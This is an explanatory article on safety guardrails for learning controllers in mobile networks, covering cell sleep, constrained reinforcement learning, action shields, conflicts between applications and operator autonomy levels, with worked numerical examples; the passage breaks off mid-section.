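# Guardrails for autonomous AI in wireless networks: preventing harm and keeping human control while the system learns

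## How learning systems control a mobile network

A mobile network links phones and other devices by radio to the internet and to one another. The company that runs it, the operator, decides how strongly each antenna transmits, which way it points, how users share the capacity and what happens when equipment fails. Engineers used to make these decisions by hand or write fixed rules for them. Operators are now handing some of these decisions to controllers, which learn from data how to run part of the network and propose or make changes to it. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the learned behaviour that limits which of a controller's actions take effect. It may be a shield, which checks each proposed action, or a fallback policy, a trusted set of rules that takes over when the learned behaviour looks unsafe.

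Cost and scale drive the change. In *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, Demirel, Soldati and Wang argue that relying on human experts slows a network's adaptation and raises its running costs. Human error during network changes also causes most outages, according to *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, a survey by TM Forum, an industry association of operators and suppliers, but the survey gives no figure. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network in the United States made around 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to the company's technology chief, as reported in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026).

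### Putting a cell to sleep

The radio access network (RAN) connects phones to the operator's central systems through antennas and the base stations that drive them. Base stations follow the specifications of 3GPP, the body that standardizes mobile networks. The basic unit is the cell, the area that one antenna sector covers on one frequency band. In a city, several cells overlap. A low-frequency cell reaches far and keeps everyone connected, while higher-frequency cells add capacity for busy hours. At three in the morning, the higher-frequency cells carry almost no traffic but still draw power, so the operator can save energy by putting some of them to sleep.

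Each base station counts its connected users, measures the share of its radio capacity in use and the power it draws, and typically reports these figures every quarter of an hour. A model takes the recent reports from a cell and its neighbours and outputs a number, such as the predicted load for the next hour. A policy, the rule that maps the observed state of the network to an action, uses that number to choose what to do. For example, it might put the cell to sleep if the predicted load is below 5% and the neighbouring cells have spare capacity. The control software then sends a configuration change to the base station, which moves any remaining phones to a neighbouring cell and switches off its transmitter. Later reports show whether the neighbouring cell handled the extra load, and when load rises, the same process turns the cell back on.

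If the forecast is wrong, the neighbouring cell becomes crowded, and people at the edge of its reach get slow service or none until the sleeping cell returns. Some of the traffic may also belong to a slice, a virtual network with its own share of resources and its own performance promise, which is recorded in a service-level agreement (SLA). If a factory has bought a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds for its machines, for example, the neighbouring cell has to meet it. Operators already automate energy saving to a high degree. The Thai operator True won a TM Forum validation for its automated energy saving in November 2025, according to the company's announcement, *True Corporation First To Secure Global TM Forum Level 4.0 AI-Driven Autonomy* (Yangyuen, 2025). True says that signal quality does not suffer.

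Where the control software runs depends on how quickly it must act. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers, specifies a platform called the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), on which an operator can install control applications from different companies. The slower part of the RIC runs rApps, which handle control loops of a second or longer and suit tasks such as cell sleep. The faster part runs xApps, which handle loops between 10 milliseconds and a second and suit tasks such as steering individual phones between cells. Any faster loop runs inside the base station. Demirel and colleagues note that link adaptation, which sets how densely the base station packs data into the signal as reception changes, may have less than a millisecond per decision. By contrast, a function that reshapes a cell's coverage works over minutes or hours.

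### Reinforcement learning

The 5% threshold in the sleep rule is an engineer's guess. Perhaps 8% would save more energy at no cost to anyone; perhaps 3% is already too much next to a stadium. Reinforcement learning replaces the guess with trial and feedback. At each step the controller observes a state *s*, such as the hour, the load on the cell and its neighbours and the number of users. It takes an action *a*: sleep or stay awake. It then receives a reward *r*, a number that scores the result. An operator might define the reward as

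*r* = *E* − *λD*

where *E* is the energy saved in kilowatt-hours, *D* is the number of users whose data rate fell below a target, and *λ* is the weight that the operator puts on their trouble. Suppose that one quarter-hour of sleep saves half a kilowatt-hour and slows three users. With *λ* = 0.1 the reward is 0.2, and the controller will tend to repeat the action. With *λ* = 0.3 it is −0.4, and the controller will tend to avoid it. A harm that *D* does not count has no effect on what the controller learns.

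Sleeping now also affects what happens later, so many methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*,*a*): the reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s*, plus all the rewards that follow, with a discount factor *γ* that makes distant ones count for less. After each step the controller corrects its estimate:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *α* [*r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*)]

The new state is *s′*, *V*(*s′*) is the estimated value of being in it, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The learned policy picks the action with the highest *Q*. But an action the controller has never tried keeps roughly its initial estimate, which may be wrong. The controller therefore has to explore by trying actions with uncertain effects and learning from the results. The simplest scheme takes a random action in a small share of cases, say 5%, and the action with the highest *Q* in the rest.

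Methods differ in how they fill in *V*(*s′*). On-policy methods estimate the value of the behaviour actually carried out, including exploration. Off-policy methods can estimate the value of one policy from data produced by another. For example, at 5:45, shortly before the first commuters arrive, a controller leaves a sleeping cell asleep for another quarter of an hour and receives a reward of 0.2. At 6:00, waking the cell has an estimated value of 2 and leaving it asleep has a value of −6, but the controller is exploring and leaves it asleep. SARSA, a standard on-policy method, uses the value of the action taken. With *γ* = 1, it moves its estimate for the 5:45 decision towards 0.2 − 6 = −5.8. Q-learning, the standard off-policy method, uses the value of the action with the highest estimate, whatever the controller did, and moves the estimate towards 0.2 + 2 = 2.2.

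The on-policy learner therefore tends to avoid situations in which its own exploratory actions could do damage. The off-policy learner has the advantage that it can learn from old records, including years of logs from a network that engineers ran by fixed rules, although those logs contain only the actions that the rules allowed.

### Frozen models, live learners and language-model agents

Not every network system called AI learns on live traffic in this way. The European Union's 6G research partnership, SNS JU, complains of loose terminology in *The AI/ML landscape for smart networks and services* (2025). It defines "agentic AI" as an autonomous system that decides and acts without human intervention, and ties the term mainly to reinforcement learning, although some of the best-known network agents run on language models.

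A frozen model finishes learning before it reaches the network. Engineers might, for example, train a load forecaster on past data, test it and install it, and its parameters then stay the same until they replace it. A frozen model can still do harm, especially once traffic drifts from the patterns in the training data, but it does not try out actions on live users to learn from the results.

A controller that keeps learning on the live network updates its policy based on the results of its actions. It can adjust to a new housing estate or a closed railway line without waiting for engineers to retrain it. However, its behaviour next month may differ from what engineers tested, and the actions it tries in order to learn affect customers.

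An agent built on a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) takes a goal in words, plans a series of steps and calls tools to carry them out, for example to query a database, make a forecast or change a configuration. The language model's parameters are often fixed, but the agent's behaviour can still change if engineers alter its instructions or if it reads records of earlier cases.

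One design may combine several of these. In Demirel and colleagues' system, small language models translate an operator's goal into a structured optimization task, a second component works out how to weigh the competing objectives, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses the radio settings. Further training raised the share of fully correct tasks the language model produced from 11.3% to 98%. The controller takes the weights as an input, so it can switch from favouring speed to favouring reliability without new learning. A system that a vendor says "adapts" therefore does not necessarily learn on the live network. Demirel and colleagues obtained their results in a simulator, where a bad trial cannot disrupt real calls.

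### Autonomy levels and where operators stand

TM Forum rates a network's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating depends on the closed loop, in which software measures, decides, acts and measures again without human intervention.

| Level | Degree of autonomy | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Engineers run the network, with software to help them monitor it |
| 1 | Assisted | Software carries out repetitive tasks that engineers set up in advance |
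| 2 | Partial | Software runs closed loops for some equipment under fixed conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Software senses changes and adjusts to them within some parts of the network |
| 4 | High | Software predicts, decides and acts in selected scenarios; people share in setting the goals |
| 5 | Full | Software does everything in all scenarios, including setting goals |

Assessors score five tasks: awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent, which means setting the goal (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). Each assessment covers one job in one part of the network, so an operator that announces Level 4 has usually reached it for something narrow. The Australian operator NBN Co earned its validation for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. Its system finds the cause, applies a fix and can roll it back, without human intervention "in the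 standard operational flow".

Learning is not among the five tasks, so a network can reach Level 4 with a model that no longer learns, and a Level 2 network can include a controller that experiments on live users. Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues (2025), however, list self-learning among the properties of an autonomous network in *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks*, a white paper from the European standards body ETSI. They also say that people must keep oversight of strategic decisions and exceptions at Level 4.

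Most operators stood between Levels 2 and 3 in March 2026, according to the TM Forum report that Fierce Network summarized. Of 125 respondents at 80 companies, 21% rated their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The number of certificates for single scenarios has grown much faster. In November 2026, TM Forum's chief executive counted 53 at Level 4 across 20 providers, up from 15 across six, and 87% of them came from Asia (TelecomTV, *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco*, 2026).

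These figures call for some caution because they rest largely on operators' self-assessments. TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective. The consultancy Accenture, also cited by Fierce Network, placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with a majority between Levels 2 and 3. Executives at Blue Planet spoke of inflated public claims in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), but the company sells automation software and so has a commercial interest in portraying operators as behind.

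Tests on production data give firmer evidence. In one such test, China Unicom scored 3.8 for fault management in its core network, the central systems behind the RAN, according to the company's announcement, *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026). The system fell short of Level 4 even though it successfully diagnosed 98.3% of faults.

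A high autonomy level does not prove safety either. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," TM Forum's Guy Lupo said in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026). In a TM Forum survey with IBM, 72% of operators considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

### Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent

Deutsche Telekom began using an agent based on a language model in its German network in November 2025. The RAN Guardian Agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 and consists of several agents that work in sequence. One searches public sources for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, watches the network in real time and recommends measures. Deutsche Telekom said at the launch that a third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources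 or adjusting configurations. Eight months earlier, the company had written in a project factsheet, *RAN Guardian Agent* (2025), that the agent "recommends or autonomously implements" corrections, but at launch it described the agent as doing both.

The agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month, according to *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI* (Geelen, 2026). During the February carnival, it checked 611 mobile sites around some 130 events and adjusted the five that reached peak load. Geelen also reports that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours, whereas the launch announcement gave a reduction from roughly an hour to a few minutes. Both are company figures without a published method. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide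 automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported in October that the company wants to extend such automation across its network while people keep approving critical changes, which apparently do not include adding capacity for a Christmas market.

It is less clear whether the RAN Guardian agent learns from live results. According to the English announcement, it documents its actions and their outcomes in order to improve. The German version, Deutsche Telekom's *KI-Agenten für das Mobilfunknetz der Telekom* (2025), says the agent stores experience and logs all measures to learn for future events. Neither version explains how it learns. The agent might read old cases before it handles a new one, or engineers might use the logs to improve it. The English announcement doesn't mention rewards, exploration or retraining Gemini on the results, so there is no basis for treating RAN Guardian as a controller that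 learns by trial and error on the live network.

### Why trials on a live network are a problem

A controller that learns this way eventually has to experiment on the live network, because a simulator contains only the behaviour that its builders thought to include, and old logs cover only what the old rules tried. To find out whether a cell can sleep at 8% load on a Friday evening, the controller or an engineer has to try it. The result affects the people in the cell at that moment, who have not agreed to take part in the experiment.

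A controller that makes a decision every 15 minutes and explores 5% of the time takes an average of 4.8 random actions per cell per day, or 48,000 across 10,000 cells. Most would probably do no harm, but nobody can be certain beforehand which ones are harmful, because the controller tries them to learn effects that aren't yet known.

The operator can forbid the controller from putting a cell to sleep when the cell's load exceeds 5%. This protects users in busier cells from the experiment, but the controller also stops collecting evidence about what would happen at 6% or 8%, so its estimates for those loads remain guesses. If the limit is too strict, the operator can never tell from the controller's own data. If an engineer later relaxes the limit, the controller will have no experience of the newly permitted range.

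## What counts as a harmful action

The 5% load limit on cell sleep is meant to protect customers' service. Load is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to whether customers would lose service. A cell at 8% load may be safe to switch off because a neighbour can take all its users, while a cell at 2% may be the only one that covers a valley. A guardrail enforces whatever definition of harm engineers give it, so a poor definition lets harmful actions through or blocks harmless ones. Engineers can define harm as a breach of a limit that applies to every action, too high an average penalty over time, worse performance than a trusted policy, or a forbidden sequence of states.

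### A limit on every action

The strictest definition gives each action *a* in state *s* a cost *c*(*s*,*a*) and requires

*c*(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ) ≤ *d*

at every time step *t*, where *d* is the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, cite voltage limits in power grids as a typical case, because a single breach can damage equipment. Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, apply a limit of this kind to cell sleep: every sleeping cell must have at least one neighbour that is awake.

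Software can check such a rule before the action takes effect, because the rule concerns the setting itself. But no controller can guarantee a hard limit on an outcome, such as delay below 20 milliseconds in every interval, because a crowd may turn up without warning. When Ko and colleagues overloaded their simulated network, more than 5% of users got poor service even with every cell switched on, so no action would have met a hard limit of 5%.

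A rule that software can check may still miss some harm. *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) describes a test of a rule that switches off small cells only when no phone is connected to them. Throughput still fell by 3.32% in an emulated city network. One likely reason is that a cell with no phones connected when the software checks it can be needed a moment later.

### A limit on the average

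An operator may accept some poor service as long as it is rare. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost *c* and a limit *C* to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. The task is to find the policy *π* that will

maximize E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*c*(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ)] ≤ *C*

Here E[ ] is the expected value when the controller follows *π*, and *γ* is the discount factor. For a network that runs indefinitely, engineers often limit the average cost per interval instead of the discounted sum.

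The Lagrangian method combines the two demands in one score. It subtracts any excess cost from the reward, weighted by a multiplier *λ*:

*L*(*π*,*λ*) = *J*ᵣ(*π*) − *λ*[*J*꜀(*π*) − *C*]

*J*ᵣ is the expected reward and *J*꜀ the expected cost. While the controller looks for a policy with a high score, the algorithm keeps adjusting the multiplier:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*[*J*꜀(*π*) − *C*])

The step size *η* sets how fast the multiplier *λ* changes. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit, falls when the cost drops below it and never becomes negative. With the Lagrangian method, the operator states how many slowed users are acceptable and the algorithm works out how much weight to give them, which the operator had to guess in the simple reward *E* − *λD*.

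Suppose again that a quarter-hour of sleep saves half a kilowatt-hour and slows three users, and that the operator allows an average of one slowed user per interval. Let *λ* start at 0.1, let *η* be 0.05, and ignore any later effects. The score for sleep is 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the controller puts the cell to sleep. This slows three users, two more than the limit, so *λ* rises to 0.2. The score for sleep is now −0.1, so the controller keeps the cell awake. That slows nobody, so *λ* falls to 0.15 and sleep becomes worthwhile again. The cell settles into sleeping one interval in three, which slows an average of exactly one user per interval.

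Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, compared controllers with and without such limits in a simulation of seven cells. Under normal traffic, the controller without limits used the least energy but had an SLA violation rate of 83.8%. The controller with limits had a violation rate of 0.7% and used 41% less energy than a network with every cell always on. Under the same traffic, a simple threshold rule caused no violations and used less energy than the limited controller, but it switched cells on and off about twice as often. These results show that a learning controller needs limits, but they are weak evidence that learning beats a well-chosen rule.

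Whether a controller stays within the limit also depends on the traffic it was trained on. A version that Kumar trained only on normal traffic had almost no violations under those conditions, but its violation rate reached 47% when demand surged. Even on familiar traffic, Lagrangian methods meet the limit only in expectation and only once learning has converged, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) points out. A controller that is still learning on a live network may exceed the limit for some time.

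A limit on average failures also allows the failures to happen all at once. Divide a day into 96 fifteen-minute intervals and count each one as failed or not. A 5% limit allows 4.8 failures, or four in practice, which may be spread across the day or form a continuous hour without service. If the operator takes the average over a 30-day month, the same limit allows 36 hours in a row. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats long-run averages as suitable for quantities such as power budgets, where a brief excess does little damage. An hour without service is a different kind of harm. One remedy is to limit a measure of risk, such as the average failure rate over the worst 5% of days, so that good days cannot offset bad ones.

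A shield that checks one action at a time cannot enforce an average limit. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) rules out step-by-step filters because a single state does not show whether a limit on the whole run will hold. To enforce a limit of four failures a day, a guardrail would have to count the failures so far and become stricter as the count approached four.

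A controller may also let service worsen towards the limit to save more energy. Ko and colleagues count a user as degraded if the user has no coverage or receives less than 80% of the data rate they need. With 50 users instead of the 100 in training, a controller with a fixed policy saved 40.1% of energy and left fewer than 1.6% of users degraded. Ko and colleagues' own method, which keeps adjusting the multiplier during operation to bring the result towards the operator's 5% target, saved 46.9% but left 4.1% of users degraded. It used the network's spare capacity to save energy rather than to serve more users well. An operator who regards 5% as the worst tolerable result should therefore be careful about setting it as the target for such a controller.

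### Comparison with a trusted policy

A third definition calls a policy harmful if it does worse than one the operator already trusts. The requirement is

*J*(*π*) ≥ *J*(*π*₀) − *ε*

where *J* measures performance, *π*₀ is the trusted policy and *ε* is the shortfall that the operator will accept. The slicing system OnSlicing, for example, learns beside a rule-based policy. Kumar uses a comparison of this kind as part of the definition of an SLA violation, which occurs when delay is too long or when throughput falls too far below that of the same network with every cell on.

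Comparing outcomes with and without an action is a better way to measure harm when the network is overloaded. With 125 users in Ko and colleagues' simulation, 10.7% were degraded under their method, more than twice the 5% limit. But 9.2% were degraded even when a separate guard stopped the controller from putting cells to sleep. Cell sleep plausibly accounts for only the difference of 1.5 percentage points, and the rest comes from a network that is too small for its traffic.

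The weakness of this definition is that it relies on a comparison with the trusted policy. Kumar can run both policies on the same simulated traffic, but a live network runs one policy at a time, so the operator has to estimate what the other would have achieved. The definition also excludes any harm that the trusted policy already causes. If the old rules left a village with poor service each evening, a new controller could do the same without its actions counting as harmful.

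### Rules about sequences of states

Some harm lies in the order of events. Engineers can write rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For the failed intervals, such a rule might be

G(failed → X awake)

G means "always" and X means "in the next interval", so the rule requires the cell to be awake in the interval after any failure. Software can turn a formula like this into a shield. If waking the cell restores service, the rule prevents the continuous hour without service. But it still allows the cell to fail in every second interval, or 48 times a day. An operator who wants failures to be rare and short therefore needs both this rule and the average limit.

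Cell-sleep designs already contain rules about order, even if their designers don't write them in temporal logic. In *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026), one application moves users out of a cell, and the base station switches the cell off only once it is empty. Ko and colleagues require at least 300 seconds between changes to the same cell. In their simulated day of 3,600 seconds, a cell can therefore change state at most twelve times and shut down at most six times, whatever the controller has learned. Such rules prevent only the sequences that engineers have thought of.

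### The only emergency cell

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), a proposal from Ericsson, describes a case that is hard for all four definitions. An energy-saving rApp finds a cell with no traffic and orders its shutdown. That cell provides the only emergency coverage in its area, so people there could no longer call for help. Whether each definition counts the shutdown as harmful depends on the information that engineers build into it.

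| Definition of harm | With traffic figures only | With emergency coverage included |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on every action | Allows the shutdown: load is zero | Blocks it if the rule protects the last emergency cell |
| Limit on the average | Allows it: no user is slowed | Still allows an hour a day without coverage at a 5% limit |
| No worse than a trusted policy | Allows it: the network carries as much traffic as before | Blocks it only if the trusted policy keeps the cell on |
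| Rule about sequences | Allows it: the cell is empty before it sleeps | Blocks it if the rule requires another cell to cover the area first |

If they use only traffic figures, all four definitions allow the shutdown. A better load forecast would not help, because the forecast of zero traffic may be correct. The cell is still valuable because someone may need it to make a call. The definition must therefore include service context, meaning what a cell is for and who depends on it. Even then, the average limit is unsuitable unless the operator sets it to zero, which makes it a hard limit.

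In Sharma's worked example, three separate checkers assess the shutdown. A rule-based checker approves it because the load is zero. A learned model rejects it because the cell provides the only emergency coverage, and a third checker finds that it would breach the minimum coverage promised in the SLA. The design requires all three to agree when an emergency slice could be affected, so it blocks the shutdown and notifies the operator. Sharma presents this as a scenario and has not tested the design on a network.

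The context has to come from the operator's records, which may be incomplete. Sharma's design bases a cell's importance on the slices it serves. In a network without slices, it treats every cell as ordinary mobile broadband by default. It would then treat the emergency cell like any other idle cell, unless an engineer had written a separate rule to protect it.

### Actions that do harm together

Two actions can each be safe alone and still cause harm together. Suppose one application detects that a cell is busy and moves some of its users to a quiet neighbouring cell, while another detects that the neighbour is quiet and puts it to sleep. Each decision is reasonable given the data available at the time, but the users are moved to a cell that is about to stop serving them. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) call this combination intolerable and treat it as a reason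 for operators to manage conflicts between applications.

The two applications can also undo each other's actions. Load balancing takes traffic away from a cell until its load falls below the sleep threshold. The energy-saving application then switches the cell off, the remaining cell becomes overloaded, and the first cell has to be switched back on. In Ko and colleagues' simulation of seven cells and 100 users, a pair of simple rules reversed between 67% and 89% of its shutdowns within six minutes. A pair of learned policies with an adjustable multiplier still reversed between 25% and 41%.

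The O-RAN Alliance divides such conflicts into three classes, as Brach del Prever and colleagues report:

- A direct conflict arises when applications control the same parameter. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power while another lowers it.
- An indirect conflict arises when applications control different parameters that affect each other or the same measure of performance, and engineers can observe the connection. Antenna tilt and handover settings, for instance, both shift the boundary at which phones change cells.
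- An implicit conflict also involves different parameters, but engineers cannot observe the connection.

The cell sleep and load balancing applications conflict indirectly, because they control different settings that both affect the load on the cells. Sharma's guardrail detects only direct conflicts, so it could approve both applications' actions.

The boundary between indirect and implicit conflicts depends on what engineers know. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, describe an implicit conflict as one that becomes visible only while the network is running. Once engineers find it and record the connection, it counts as indirect. Wadud and colleagues also complain that the Alliance's definitions are incomplete and that some researchers contradict them. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine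 Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), for example, uses "implicit" for cases where one parameter changes another. Conflict counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of conflicts between two applications on real radio equipment with one 5G cell, three slices and five phones. One application divided the cell's capacity among the slices, starting from shares of 34%, 33% and 33%. It took capacity from slices that were not using it and gave up to five percentage points to slices that were full. The second application guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice. The researchers switched off all conflict resolution and ran the system for 276 control cycles, or about 17 minutes.

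They adapted the three classes to this set-up. A direct conflict occurred when a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share, and the detector logged 147 of these. An indirect conflict occurred when the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, which happened 49 times. An implicit conflict occurred when a slice's share changed at least four times within a set period, which happened 11 times.

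The experiment made most of these conflicts inevitable. No slice could receive more than 39%, so every guarantee of 40% was too high, and three such guarantees added up to 120%. Each round of guarantees therefore produced three direct conflicts and one indirect conflict, which is why there are exactly three times as many direct conflicts as indirect ones. Sinha and colleagues add that ordinary swings in traffic could have caused the 11 implicit conflicts. The experiment shows that a detector can find contradictory commands on real equipment, but not how often they would occur in an operator's network. The researchers also did not measure how each conflict affected the phones' service.

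Conflicts between applications vary widely in how much harm they cause. When Brach del Prever and colleagues ran an application that maximizes throughput alongside one that saves energy, throughput was about half what the first application achieved alone. The pair also used more radio capacity than the energy-saving application alone, so neither achieved its goal. Even when the applications had similar goals, users could lose 16% of their throughput. By contrast, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) reports tests in which two applications conflicted strongly over capacity but the effect on throughput was much smaller. A guardrail that blocked every conflict would therefore block some that hardly affect users.

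Operators can avoid some conflicts by letting only one application control each setting. In *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025), only the energy-saving rApp may switch cells on or off, which it does about once every nine minutes. The application that moves users between cells works within the rApp's plan. This keeps the two from conflicting over a sleeping cell, but it slows the response to traffic changes.

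### Who chooses the limit

In these designs, the operator chooses the limit, which affects both its electricity bill and its customers' service. Ko and colleagues compared policies trained for different limits. When an average of about 3% of users had poor service at any given time, the network saved 21.1% of its energy. At about 10%, it saved 32%. *ONDT* (2026), which describes a test platform for network applications, reports a similar tradeoff, with energy savings of around 35% for an increase of three to four percentage points in the share of throughput failures. Simulations can quantify this tradeoff but cannot settle whether it is fair, because the operator keeps the savings while users get worse service.

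A factory that buys a network slice can negotiate its limit in the SLA. Ordinary subscribers usually have no such agreement for the cell they are in, so their protection depends on which measures the operator tracks. In Wadud and colleagues' design, the operator chooses the important measures and their thresholds, and the software looks for a conflict only after one of them crosses its threshold. If the operator doesn't track a certain kind of harm, the system records no conflict.

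An average over a whole cell can hide complete failure for a few people. If 198 users each receive 50 megabits per second and two receive nothing, the average is 49.5, only 1% below full service. A limit on the share of degraded users can also allow such failures. In a network with 100 users, a 5% limit is met even if the same five people never have service. They may all live at the edge of a cell that the controller has learned to put to sleep.

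Automatic adjustment can make service worse for some users. The software in *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* monitors the average outage across the system and puts cells to sleep more readily when that average falls below the permitted range. If service improves in the city centre, the average outage falls, and the software may then switch off more cells elsewhere.

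The operator can instead set a separate limit for each area or each user. This prevents good service in one place from making up for failure in another, but it requires separate measurements and may leave the controller with few cells it can put to sleep. The measurements may also be incomplete, because a phone without a signal cannot report the outage until it reconnects.

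## Checking each action before it reaches the network

A written rule that protects the only emergency cell in a valley has no effect until software compares it with each command on its way to the base station. A shield makes this comparison. For every state *s*, it returns a safe set, Safe(*s*), which contains the actions it allows in that state. If the controller's policy is *π*, the network carries out a shielded policy *π*′:

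*π*′(*s*) = *π*(*s*) if *π*(*s*) is in Safe(*s*)

*π*′(*s*) = another action from Safe(*s*) otherwise

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. A shield changes nothing as long as the controller stays inside the safe set. Engineers still have to decide which allowed action replaces a blocked one and how to work out the safe set.

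### Four ways to change an action

Suppose a controller sets the transmit power of a cell. Engineers allow between 10 and 20 watts, because less would leave homes at the edge of the cell without a signal and more would interfere with the next cell. The controller proposes 25 watts.

Clamping moves the value to the nearest end of the range:

*a*′ = min(max(*a*, 10), 20)

The base station therefore transmits at 20 watts. Clamping takes almost no computing time, but it can make a setting fluctuate when the allowed range depends on conditions. Suppose the engineers lower the upper limit to 15 watts whenever the neighbouring cell's load exceeds 70%. If successive load readings are 69%, 71%, 69%, 72% and 68%, the limit changes four times, and the power jumps between 20 and 15 watts each time.

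Hysteresis prevents this by using a different threshold in each direction. The limit falls to 15 watts when the load exceeds 70% but returns to 20 only when the load drops below 60%. With the same five reports, the limit changes once. However, the cell sometimes transmits at lower power than necessary. The shield also has to store the current limit, so that limit becomes part of the state *s*.

Masking suits a controller that chooses from a list. If the base station offers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 watts, the mask removes 5, 25 and 30 before the controller chooses. Suppose the controller estimates the value of 25 watts at 9, 15 watts at 7, 20 watts at 6 and 10 watts at 4. With 25 watts removed, it picks 15. Clamping would have produced 20, which is closer to the original proposal but has a lower estimated value. Brorholt and colleagues use masking with Q-learning, where software can select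 the allowed action with the highest value. If a policy outputs probabilities instead, the software sets those of blocked actions to zero and scales up the rest. Either way, the shield needs access to the controller's internal scores, and an operator who buys an application as a closed product may see only its final command.

Projection handles limits that tie several settings together. Suppose the cell shares a power supply with a second cell on the same mast, and the two may use 30 watts in total. The controller proposes 20 and 16 watts. Each value is within its own range, so clamping changes neither, but together they exceed the limit by 6 watts. Projection finds the allowed combination *x* that is closest to the proposal *a*:

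*a*′ = the *x* in Safe(*s*) that minimizes ‖*x* − *a*‖²

Here it takes 3 watts from each cell, which leaves 17 and 13. A simpler correction multiplies both values by 30/36 to keep their ratio, which gives 16.7 and 13.3. Both results stay within the power limit, but the setting closest to the original in watts may not be the one that changes service the least. If people at the edge of the second cell need 14 watts, both corrections cut them off.

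The last option is to discard the proposal and use a safe default, such as 15 watts. Engineers can test a single default thoroughly, but the power is then set to 15 watts whether the proposal was 21 watts or 30. A common alternative is to keep the previous setting, although a power level that was safe at 3 a.m. may not be safe at 8 a.m.

In *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, Ibrahim and Nordin (2026) tested both a minimal correction and a cautious default. In their simulation, 30 devices compete for four channels, and a learned scheduler picks up to four devices in each of 1,000 time slots. A graph records which pairs of devices would interfere too strongly. If the scheduler picks such a pair, the shield keeps only a subset of the chosen devices that has no conflicts. In the full design, each correction also uses up part of a budget. When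 the budget runs low, only one device may transmit until the budget recovers.

The unshielded scheduler served about 4,000 packets per run. It served between 2,300 and 2,700 with the subset correction alone, and about 1,000 with the budget added. Both shielded versions carried out only schedules that had passed the check, so by the paper's own measure the budget more than halved throughput without making any schedule safer. Ibrahim and Nordin deliberately chose a tight budget and expect a looser one to reduce throughput less. The figure for the unshielded scheduler is probably too high, because it reaches the theoretical maximum even though many of its schedules must have contained conflicts.

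Ibrahim and Nordin call their method "proof-carrying" and claim provable safety. The proof is a check that the chosen devices have no conflict in the simulator's graph. The graph lists only conflicts between pairs of devices, but interference from several devices adds up. Suppose three devices each have a signal strength of 1, background noise is 0.1, and each signal must be at least 0.8 times the interference plus noise. Any two devices can transmit together, because 1/1.1 is about 0.91, but all three cannot, because 1/2.1 is about 0.48. All three would still pass the check because no pair conflicts.

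Every shield also depends on fresh measurements. If the neighbouring cell's load was 55% in the last quarter-hourly report and has since risen to 80%, the shield still allows 20 watts, although the limit under its rule is 15 watts at that load. Engineers can ask for more frequent reports, or have the shield apply the stricter limit whenever the latest report is too old.

### Written rules and a model of the network

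Engineers can specify a power range of 10 to 20 watts and directly check whether an action stays within it. A rule about coverage or signal quality is harder to enforce, because the shield has to predict what an action will do. *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly from Ericsson, combines rules in temporal logic with a model of the network to control antenna tilt. An antenna that points further down gives a stronger signal over a smaller area and interferes less with its neighbours. If it points too far down, people at the edge of the cell lose coverage.

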